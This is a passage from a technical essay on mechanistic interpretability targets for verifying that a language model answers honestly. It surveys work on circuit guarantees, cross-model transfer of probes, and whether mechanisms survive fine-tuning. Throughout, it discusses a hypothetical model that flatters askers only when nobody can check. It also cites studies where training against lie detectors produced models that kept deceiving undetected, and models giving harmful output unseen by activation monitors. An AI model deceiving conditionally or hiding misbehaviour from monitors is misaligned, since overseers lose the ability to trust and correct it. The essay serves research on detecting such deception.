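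Software can already produce a more limited guarantee. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if its output on given reference inputs stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output when the rest of the network is set to the values it reaches on any input in a specified region. They join the model to a copy of the circuit, give the copy activations from a second input in place of the rest of the network, and use a verification program to check whether any second input in the region breaks the tolerance. For a yes-or-no question, if the model scores "yes" 3 points above "no" and each score can move by at most 1, the answer can't change.

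| Method | Values given to the remainder | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Random values from the data | An estimate of average performance | Small transformers |
| Hadad and colleagues | Every value reachable from a region of inputs | A guarantee for chosen reference inputs | Image classifiers |
| Gross and colleagues | The most harmful values | A guaranteed average over all inputs | One-layer transformers |

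*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees to attention mechanisms in GPT-2, within a small neighbourhood of an input. However, the slack in its bounds grows with network size and reaches 30.2 percentage points in one GPT-2 layer.

A guaranteed average, like a measured one, can hide disagreement on a small share of questions. To rule out K in the example, a proof would have to guarantee that the model follows T on more than 97.5% of all questions, and even the 95.3% bound for a toy model would be too loose. But K never agrees with T on uncheckable questions with an unwelcome truth, so a guarantee of just 30% agreement on those questions would rule it out. Such a proof would need a formal definition of "uncheckable", which nobody has for questions in ordinary language.

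### What a target can demand of the remainder

It isn't reasonable to require that a description explain everything, since H would fail too. The target can instead demand that the remainder have no effect on the answer when somebody replaces it:

The test keeps the activations that carry T and replaces all other activations with values from another factual question of the same format. The answer must stay the same, including when the other question is uncheckable and its asker hopes for the opposite answer.

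H passes, but K fails because the replacement brings in M = 0 and a value of P that differs from T. The tester doesn't need to find M or P, which is an advantage over the four-question test, which required knowing which activations carry M. The choice of source questions is still crucial, because K's answer would rarely change if they were drawn at random from the original 1,000 questions.

The test now depends mostly on finding T correctly. If the tester misses a copy of T that the model uses, the replacement overwrites it and an honest model may fail, but further work can correct this false alarm. Keeping activations that already contain the answer is more dangerous, because then no replacement can change the answer and K passes. The replacement must therefore come before the model computes an answer, and the tester should first check the supposed T on instructed wrong answers, as before.

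The tester can also replace the remainder in pieces. In C, the system in which one component pushes the answer towards P and another cancels the push, replacing both together doesn't change the answer, but replacing only one may, because the two effects may no longer cancel. A developer who plans further training should require that the answer stay the same whether the remainder is replaced all at once or in pieces. If the description uses a feature dictionary, the dictionary's error should be one of the pieces.

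Finally, the target should state how many changed answers it tolerates in each group of questions. If 300 randomly chosen replacements within a group change no answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed answers in that group is below about 1%. This statistical estimate is much weaker than a proof, but it is feasible for a large model and concerns the questions on which K would lie.

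## Carrying the target to another model

The honesty target is stated without reference to any layer or direction, so it applies to any model that represents something as true (T). In the first model, the tester found the direction that carries T and the activations that carry M (the model's sense that somebody can check), and concluded that the model is honest. Whether these findings hold for another model depends on how similar two separately trained networks are inside.

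### Four versions of universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for places where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, in four image classifiers of different designs. They described this evidence as anecdotal. Stronger evidence would have to show that the features are the same rather than merely correlated. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same pictures but are different features.

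They also wrote that if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The hypothesis might also be partly true, in which case some lessons would transfer between models and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

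"Analogous" could mean several things, and they differ in what a tester could reuse:

| Version | What two networks share | What a tester could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | Individual units with the same roles, perhaps in a different order | A monitor that reads particular units, once somebody has matched them |
| Same directions | Each feature has the same coordinates in both networks | A probe or steering vector, unchanged |
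| Same directions after a rotation | The features keep their arrangement, but the whole arrangement has turned | A probe or steering vector, after one matrix multiplication |
| Same algorithm | The same variables and rules, whatever carries them | The verdict, for the questions it covered, but no locations |

A computational target concerns only the model's answers, so a developer can apply it to a new model without making any of these assumptions. The same is true of an algorithmic target, but the verdict on the old model holds for the new one only if both run the same algorithm. A developer can reuse a target that names a direction only if both models have the same directions or the rotation between them is known.

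Rotations matter because the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token has no natural axes. Rotating the list and adjusting all the weights that read from it or write to it would leave the outputs the same, apart from complications with a rescaling step. Nothing therefore makes separate training runs settle on the same axes. The neurons inside an MLP block are different because the activation function is applied to each one separately, so reordering them leaves the outputs the same but mixing them would not.

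Suppose the old model stores T in its first coordinate and P in its second, and the new model stores the same pair rotated by 90 degrees, as (−P, T). A tester who still reads the first coordinate as T will get −P, which is the asker's hopes with the sign reversed.

Shared features are also not enough for a verdict on one model to apply to another. The honest H and the flatterer K may represent T, P and M in exactly the same way and differ only in how their answers depend on those representations.

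### How similar are separately trained networks?

Two papers from 2024 suggested that universality might hold for language models. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that recur across training runs of GPT-2. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) criticizes this literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. Later results suggest that whether universality holds depends on what one compares.

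Attention heads are easy to compare across models because a head's attention pattern is a table of how much each token attends to the others. Two models given the same tokens produce tables of the same shape, so their coordinates don't need to be aligned first. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small GPT-like designs from different random starting weights, 50 times each for designs with two, four or eight layers and five times each for those with 12. For each head in one model, they found the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of another model. A head's stability is its similarity to this closest match, averaged over prompts and over the other models.

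In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth, and it recovered towards the end. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Searching all layers for a match raised the scores only slightly. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable with almost no loss in performance. If anything, the scores overstate stability, because two heads in one model can both be matched to the same head in the other.

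Bali and colleagues also found that the main stream of activations was more stable than the heads. But they measured the stream with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations, so the stream could look stable even if every direction in it had moved.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's activations, used it to reconstruct the activations of the others, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the sites tested. From the third layer on it was negative, which is worse than guessing the average.

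McCann then fitted a rotation between two copies. If each row of the matrices X_old and X_new holds the two copies' activations on the same token, the method finds the rotation R that minimises

‖X_new·R − X_old‖.

One batch of text was enough to find the rotation. With the rotation applied, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, so the copies did not seem to share any preferred axes.

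High reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In a small two-layer model that McCann also studied, an autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A good score after rotation may therefore show mainly that the rotation lined up the overall spread of the activations. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation on this test rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. "Same directions after a rotation" is therefore roughly right for the activations as a whole but only partly right for single features, which T and M may well be.

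McCann also found that autoencoders trained separately on different copies had learned nearly the same feature directions without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). This is puzzling because if a random rotation separated the copies, the best match among a few thousand features should be about 0.2. One possibility is that the autoencoders started from the same initial values and training hardly moved these directions, in which case the match would come from the autoencoders and not from the networks.

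### Unstable tools and different networks

Two autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed on Gemini's embedding model, which turns a text into one vector. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of features with a match fell from 91.8% in autoencoders with 512 features to 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768.

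The embedding model was the same throughout, so all the disagreement comes from the tool. The number of matched features still rose with dictionary size, from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, and that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. Consistent with this, common features in the larger dictionaries were much more likely than rare ones to have a match in every even larger dictionary. So if a tester can't find a match for a rare feature in a new model, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

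They also compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from two different embedding models, Gemini's and Nemotron's. The models' vectors have different lengths, so they compared features by when they were active instead of by direction. About 11,000 features, or 8%, matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5. They suggest that models may share a set of "platonic atoms" and that larger models learn more of them, which would explain why representations grow more alike as models get larger. But the 8% figure doesn't measure how much the two models share, because the dictionaries differed as well as the networks.

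| Comparison | Did the network change? | Did the tool change? | What a mismatch reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues: attention patterns | Yes | No, since there was no tool to train | The networks |
| McCann: one autoencoder on nine copies | Yes | No | The networks |
| Peng and colleagues: two seeds, one model | No | Yes | The tool |
| Peng and colleagues: Gemini and Nemotron | Yes | Yes | Either or both |

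A tester can check whether features fail to match because the models differ or because the dictionary method is inconsistent by training two dictionaries on the old model and one on the new, and comparing all three by the same measure. If 55% of features match between the old model's own dictionaries and 50% match across models, most of the mismatch comes from the dictionary method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a more thorough version, which trains many autoencoders on the same data and estimates the probability that each feature reappears. A tester could restrict a target to features that nearly always reappear.

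Features that point in the same direction may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have similar effects on the output when removed. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Same concepts, different layers

Wilam compared two code-writing models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Programming languages have a fixed list of constructs, such as the "for" loop, so researchers can look for the same concepts in both models. Wilam tested 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each one, some prompts used the construct and others contained only its keyword, for example in a comment. Wilam measured the share of a construct's active neurons that did not also respond to the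 keyword alone.

Largely the same constructs had the most circuitry of their own in each model. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The construct-specific share peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek.

Part of that gap may come from the measure. Wilam used the same fixed threshold to count neurons as active in both models, although their activations may differ in scale. For six of the Python constructs, DeepSeek had almost no active neurons before about layer 10, so a peak at layer 6 or 7 may rest on very few neurons. Wilam also ablated neurons to test whether they mattered, but only for Qwen on Python, where four of seven constructs passed clearly.

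Even so, the result suggests that if T, P and M were useful variables in the old model, a tester can reasonably look for them in the new one, but should not expect to reuse a location such as "layer 20".

### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their procedure, called Congruity, samples some of them:

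1. Find the parts of each model that make no difference to its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants. A variant should still run the original's algorithm, because only idle parts have changed.
3. Run two variants of model 1 and one variant of model 2 on the same inputs, and record their activations.
4. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's, in both directions. Score 1 if model 1's variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of model 2, and 0 otherwise.
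5. Swap the roles of the two models and score again. Repeat the whole comparison n times and add up the scores to get s.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose n = 100, which gives 200 comparisons. If the models run the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer than the outsider about half the time, so s is about 100 and congruity is about 1. If the sibling is always closer, s is 200 and congruity is 0. If the sibling is closer 180 times, congruity is 0.2.

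Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the algorithms. A network decides whether ten numbers are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. The researchers designed six algorithms by hand, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates. One sorts the list in descending order, adds 0, 1, 2 and so on to the entries, and checks whether the results are all equal. With three numbers, the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 3, 3 and passes, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 2, 3, 3 and fails. Another algorithm replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks for repeats. It turns 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1 and also rejects it.

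They wrote each algorithm as a transformer and produced 100 networks that implement it, with two to six layers and very different widths. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they could hardly be distinguished by accuracy. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms, so the score also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

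Sun and Toneva tested real language models on indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Similar dimensions alone do not explain this pattern, since Pythia's smallest and largest models differ in size by more than a factor of ten. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if they ran the same algorithm. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with one GPT-2 model each, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

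The procedure assumes that a linear map can relate the activations of similar algorithms. It also requires knowing in advance which parts are idle, although this is easier than finding a minimal circuit. The alterations set the level at which the procedure compares the models. If they change only a few heads, the variants stay close to the original and the comparison is fine-grained. We also can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

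Sun and Toneva prove a bound that makes some of this precise. They measure the distance between two algorithms by the distance between their sets of implementations, and show that it is at most

spread₁ + spread₂ + (distance between the models' activations) + error terms,

where an algorithm's spread is the largest distance between two of its own implementations. The rule A = T is so abstract that its implementations can differ in almost every way. Its spread is therefore large, and similar activations guarantee little about it.

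The choice of questions matters as much here as in any other test of the honesty target. Suppose a tester compares the old model, H, with the new one, K, on quiz questions. K's flattery circuit is idle on those questions, so the procedure treats it as a part that makes no difference, and the two models may well look congruent. The comparison therefore needs uncheckable questions whose true answers are unwelcome. Even then, K's switch may account for so little of the activations' variance that it barely affects a linear similarity score. A low score, in turn, does not show that the new model is dishonest, because that model may realize A = T in a different way.

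### Moving probes and steering vectors

McCann also tested whether steering vectors work in another network. Each vector was the difference between the average activations on two opposite sets of sentences, such as positive and negative ones. McCann built three vectors in one copy of Pythia-70m and added them, unchanged, to other copies. The vectors changed the other copies' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's.

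McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure records only how much the output changed, not whether a vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. Adding a vector in an arbitrary direction might change the output just as much. McCann also recommends rotating a vector before using it in another model, but offers evidence only that vectors fail without the rotation, not that rotating them works.

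In the small two-layer model, the copies shared their input and output weights. A vector for bracket nesting depth worked almost equally well in the other copies, presumably because the shared output weights held its direction in place. This suggests that it is easier to carry a target to an updated version of a model, which starts from the old weights, than to a new model. McCann cites Kissane and colleagues, who found in 2024 that autoencoders transfer between a base model and its chat version with only light fine-tuning. But long training can move the axes. In one Pythia model, an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 at step 143,000, which rose to 0.73 after McCann fitted a rotation.

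A rotation can't connect models of different widths, because their activations have different numbers of coordinates. For such models, Alan Chen and colleagues (2025) learned affine maps, which can also stretch, squash and shift the activations. According to McCann, they used a small model's autoencoders as the starting point for training a larger model's, which saved a good deal of computation. A direction for T carried over to another model would also be only a starting point, because the tester would still have to check that T can be read from it and that it affects the answer.

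### Three ways to check a new model

The tester can **find the mechanism afresh** by repeating the whole search for T, P and M in the new model, along with all the checks for rival circuits, other uses and unexplained computation. This requires the fewest assumptions and the most work. Most of that work takes researchers' time, and the computing can be modest. Wilam's extraction took about 24 hours on one GPU for both code models and both languages, though the grammar supplied a ready-made list of concepts, and no such list exists for honesty. The typical mistake is to accept something that resembles T, such as the answer the model is about to give, because the old model had a T in a similar place.

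The tester can also **learn a map from the old model** by running both models on the same text, fitting a rotation or an affine map, and using it to carry the old directions across. This takes one batch of text and a short calculation. Unlike distributed alignment search, it uses a map fitted to ordinary text, which contains nothing about honesty and which nobody can tune until the model passes. The map typically aligns common features but misses rare ones. If M hardly varies in the text, getting M wrong barely affects the fit. The text should therefore include many questions that nobody can check, from people who clearly hope for a particular answer, and the tester should check the fit on those separately.

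**Verifying only the algorithm** means using Congruity to compare the new model with an old one that has already passed. The tester doesn't have to search for T, and most of the work is running the variants. When the test fails, it typically either passes a model that flatters because the questions never triggered the flattery, or rejects an honest model that works differently. The test also doesn't provide a direction to monitor or edit, so it isn't enough for a team that has to watch the model in use. It might be enough for a customer who wants to know whether an update has changed how a model works, if the supplier gives access to the activations.

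It makes sense to start with the easiest method that could work. For an updated version of the same model, the tester can first try the old directions unchanged. If they fail, or if the model is new, a map gives a first guess about where T is, and a fresh search is necessary only if that guess is wrong. Congruity is most useful as a warning, because a low score against the previous version is a reason not to rely on earlier results.

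None of these shortcuts replaces interventions on the new model, such as the four-question test, because H and K can share every feature. The questions, controls and tolerated error rates can carry over unchanged from the old model.

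## The objection that mechanisms change too easily to anchor a target

All the checks so far apply to a model with fixed weights. But developers change the weights whenever they fine-tune a model, and sometimes replace the whole design. If the mechanism behind honest answers can change each time, a developer may doubt that a target should mention mechanisms at all.

Some AI safety researchers argue that multiple realizability limits every safety method that works from a model's causal parts. Such methods rest on what these researchers call the causal–mechanistic paradigm, the belief that people can break an AI system into small causal components and use them to build an exact explanation of its behaviour. They define a system's substrate as whatever the system runs on, which depends on what one is studying. In Marr's terms, it covers both the algorithmic and the implementational level. A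 substrate-flexible risk is a danger that stays the same while the structures that produce it change.

### The argument step by step

1. Methods based on causal parts assume that the structures researchers can find today will stay recognisable as AI systems become more capable.
2. They also assume that facts about those structures allow reliable predictions about behaviour in new situations.
3. But one behaviour can have many realizations, and a network can switch between them.
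4. More capable systems, and the people and AI systems that build them, will have more ways to change the structures and more reasons to do so.
5. A safety claim that rests on a particular structure can therefore stop being true while the danger remains.

The evidence for switching comes from self-repair and from experiments in which models produced harmful output while monitors of their activations detected nothing wrong. The claim about more capable systems rests mostly on scenarios. In the mildest, which is already common, developers give a model tools and a memory, and plans that a probe used to find inside the model end up in a file of notes. In others, AI systems design new architectures or modify themselves, or several models that each look harmless carry out a deception together.

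A 1996 experiment illustrates the worry about automated design. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a chip circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The winning circuit needed some components that would have looked idle to an engineer with only the wiring diagram. They had no connection to the path from input to output, but the circuit used electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts.

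### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp is unlikely to capture what they do. It leaves out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

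They also cite past results in the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months, and its explanation of how the model did one task worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results.

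The point about unusual cases is correct and applies directly to the honesty target. In the earlier example, K, the system that flatters when nobody can check, did so on only 25 of 1,000 questions. But a target only has to establish how the answer (A) depends on what the model represents as true (T), what the asker wants to hear (P) and whether somebody seems able to check (M). It doesn't have to explain the whole model.

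The alternative recommended in the AI Frontiers essay is also closer to a mechanism-based target than the essay's title suggests. That alternative is representation engineering, which studies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. The essay proposes checking directly whether a model's representations meet a safety objective, and "A depends on T" could be such an objective. The essay therefore argues more against stating targets over neurons and small circuits than against stating them over internals at all.

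Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Mechanisms are nested, as ion channels are in neurons and neurons in brains, and no single level is the only mechanistic one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This answers the complaint that the field starts from the smallest parts, but it doesn't show that any level is stable when the weights change.

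### From many realizations to no useful target

The argument from substrates is right about claims that concern a particular structure. A target that names a direction in layer 20 can fail in this way. But multiple realizability doesn't justify concluding that nobody can state a useful target over mechanisms. A law against counterfeiting can cover every currency without mentioning paper or ink, although the machine that checks banknotes in a shop depends on both, and the shop may have to replace it when a new note comes out. "A depends on T, and not on P or M" is like the law, whereas a probe or a translation map is like the machine.

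The critics reasonably reply that theories that fit every system leave out details that matter in practice. For example, quicksort and mergesort are equally fast in the standard analysis of algorithms, but quicksort makes better use of a processor's memory. Similarly, the algorithmic target still applies when the circuit changes partly because it doesn't include T's location. Someone has to find T again in each new system, which takes skilled work that no formula can replace.

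The objection is about how much work checking takes, which depends on how much mechanisms change in practice. Training might favour a few of the many possible realizations. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the circuit for choosing between two names through the training of several Pythia models. Attention heads joined and left the circuit. For each step of the algorithm, the researchers ablated the components that were supposed to carry it out, and divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could have influenced the step. These ratios didn't shift dramatically when the heads changed. The algorithm stayed roughly the same while its parts changed, as a defender of algorithmic targets would hope.

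Results on fine-tuning are more mixed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) took a circuit that Llama-7B uses to keep track of objects in boxes, evaluated the same components in three fine-tuned versions of the model, and concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced the existing mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that circuits for arithmetic tasks gained and lost components and connections during fine-tuning. The circuits found at each checkpoint were over 80% faithful on most tasks, which shows that researchers could find a good circuit each time but not that the circuits all ran the same algorithm.

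Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found that features can persist while their role changes. They compared six base models with their chat versions. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base models also reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well. But where the two versions' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both.

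They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, only five were also among the top 64 in the base model. Adding a direction built from the chat model's 64 features made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for a direction built from the base model's 64. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the function of existing features. A tester who finds T unchanged after fine-tuning therefore still has to check what T does.

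### When the test becomes part of training

Multiple realizability is a bigger problem when developers train a model to pass the test for the target. Suppose they penalise the model whenever a probe detects that P is influencing an answer. Training can reduce the penalty equally well by removing P's influence or by changing it into a form the probe misses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

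Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) illustrates the difference between training on a test and saving it until training is finished. Suppose that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so if the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

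If the developer trains on the test instead, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. The example assumes that a small change in weights can turn any misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes it. This is multiple realizability within a single training run. He concedes that the 10% is an intuition about training, whereas the 50% follows from the numbers.

Keeping the test in reserve works less well if the training methods tend to succeed or fail together, as one commenter expected. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after one failure has only a 10% chance, and one that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a pass whether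 or not the methods work. Developers should therefore report how many models failed before the one they released.

There are also arguments for training on internals. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that all alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that some properties may be easier to specify inside the model, such as whether it did something for the right reasons. The honesty target is one such property. Nanda also doubts that anyone has yet shown that interpretability is a reliable final test. If it isn't, developers lose less by training on it.

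Experiments support neither a ban nor a general permission. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used an internal lie detector to help label training data. Some of the resulting models were honest, and others kept deceiving without being caught. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model explored during training, and how strongly training kept it close to the original model. In their setup, a lie the detector missed received a higher reward than a truthful answer.

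Nanda argues that such training sometimes works because it tends to take the easiest path. If raters reward flattery, a penalty on visible flattery makes hidden flattery the behavior that earns the most reward. A fairly weak penalty may be enough when raters have no preference for flattery, because the model loses no reward by answering honestly. It therefore makes sense to correct the reward before adding a penalty based on internals. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe during the run than about training against a fixed probe, because retraining may produce a model that no probe can read easily.

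According to *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, it is better to train on some proxies and hold others in reserve. For the honesty target, a developer could train on answers to checkable questions and on whether answers stay consistent when hints about the asker's hopes change, and keep the interventions on T, P and M for the final test. If developers train on an intervention test, passing it becomes much weaker evidence, and they need a new test that differs in more than wording.

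### What to recheck after a change

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused large drops (at least 0.05 in AUROC) in 1% to 3% of cases, and none of the 840 quantized cases fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

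The information had usually moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair also worked in all 111 cases that needed one. It fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both models. Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning. For the honesty target, a repaired probe shows only that T can still be read, not that the answer still depends on T.

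A switch to a different model calls for coordinates that both models share. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a few hundred shared examples, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change these angles, so a probe trained on the angles in one model can run on another without fitting a map between the two. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing.

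The probes did worst on the data closest to the honesty target. When they had to pick the correct one of two options, their average AUROC fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% on science questions, but from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, they therefore kept 58% of their original advantage over guessing. Some of the successful transfer on science questions may also reflect A rather than T, since the two probably rarely differ on easy questions.

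A new architecture can also require new tools. Mamba, for example, processes text by repeatedly updating a stored state and has no explicit attention patterns. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that its computation is equivalent to an implicit form of attention, but they still had to adapt tools built for transformers to make use of this equivalence.

A reasonable schedule for the honesty target would be:

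| Change | What may have changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Usually little that a probe reads | A sample of the probes and interventions |
| Fine-tuning | Where T, P and M are, and what they affect | The translation map, then every intervention, especially on uncheckable questions with unwelcome answers |
| New architecture | Possibly everything, including whether the model has a T | The whole procedure, with old results only as a guide to where to look |
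| New tools or memory | The routes by which P can reach the answer | Interventions on notes and tool results as well as activations |

The researchers who warn about substrates propose having AI agents adapt general ideas to each new system, which could make these rechecks much less work. But an agent that tries maps until one passes will overfit, so the limits on permitted maps would have to apply to agents too.

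### Combining mechanism-based and behavioural targets

Purely behavioural targets face the same problem when a model is updated. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue that black-box tests certify nothing about a model that somebody will later update. They cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase a model's safety training.

The two kinds of target are more useful together if their tests fail in different ways. In MacDermott's example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned, and passing a second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise that to 90%. A quiz that H and K both pass would add nothing. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* combined a probe with a language model that read the text of the cases where the probe was least certain. The combination did better than either alone, even when the language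 model was weaker than the probe.

Williams and colleagues stress that behaviour is also evidence about mechanisms. If a model passes every intervention test but changes its answer when only the asker's hopes change, the tester has missed a route from P to the answer. If it fails an intervention test but behaves well, the map may be out of date, or the behavioural tests may have left out the circumstances in which it flatters.

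Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives another reason to look for those circumstances. People outside the research team are more likely to respond to bad behavior they can see than to a reading of activations. If setting M to 0 makes a model flatter people, the tester should look for ordinary questions that produce the same flattery without any intervention.
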